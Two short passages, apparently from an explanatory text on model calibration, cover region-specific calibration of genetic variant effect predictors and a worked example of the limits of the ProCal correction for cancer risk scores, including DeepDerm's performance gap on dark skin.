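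Some corrections also make a model better at ranking cases, as in face recognition. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* describes a similar gain for models that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. Calibrating these models separately for different kinds of position in a protein raised the AUC of several of them. Such gains are possible when the same original score means different things in different regions, because a common scale improves comparisons between regions.

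A correction based only on confidence and density cannot distinguish between patients for whom both are the same. Suppose 100 patients in a sparse region all have a stated risk of 2%, but 20 of them have cancer. ProCal would raise the stated risk to 20% for all 100. The doctor would then find all 20 cancers, but only by ordering biopsies for every patient. Avoiding the 80 unnecessary biopsies would require a model that can distinguish cancerous lesions from benign ones, and the training that closed DeepDerm's gap on dark skin used new images of patients with dark skin.
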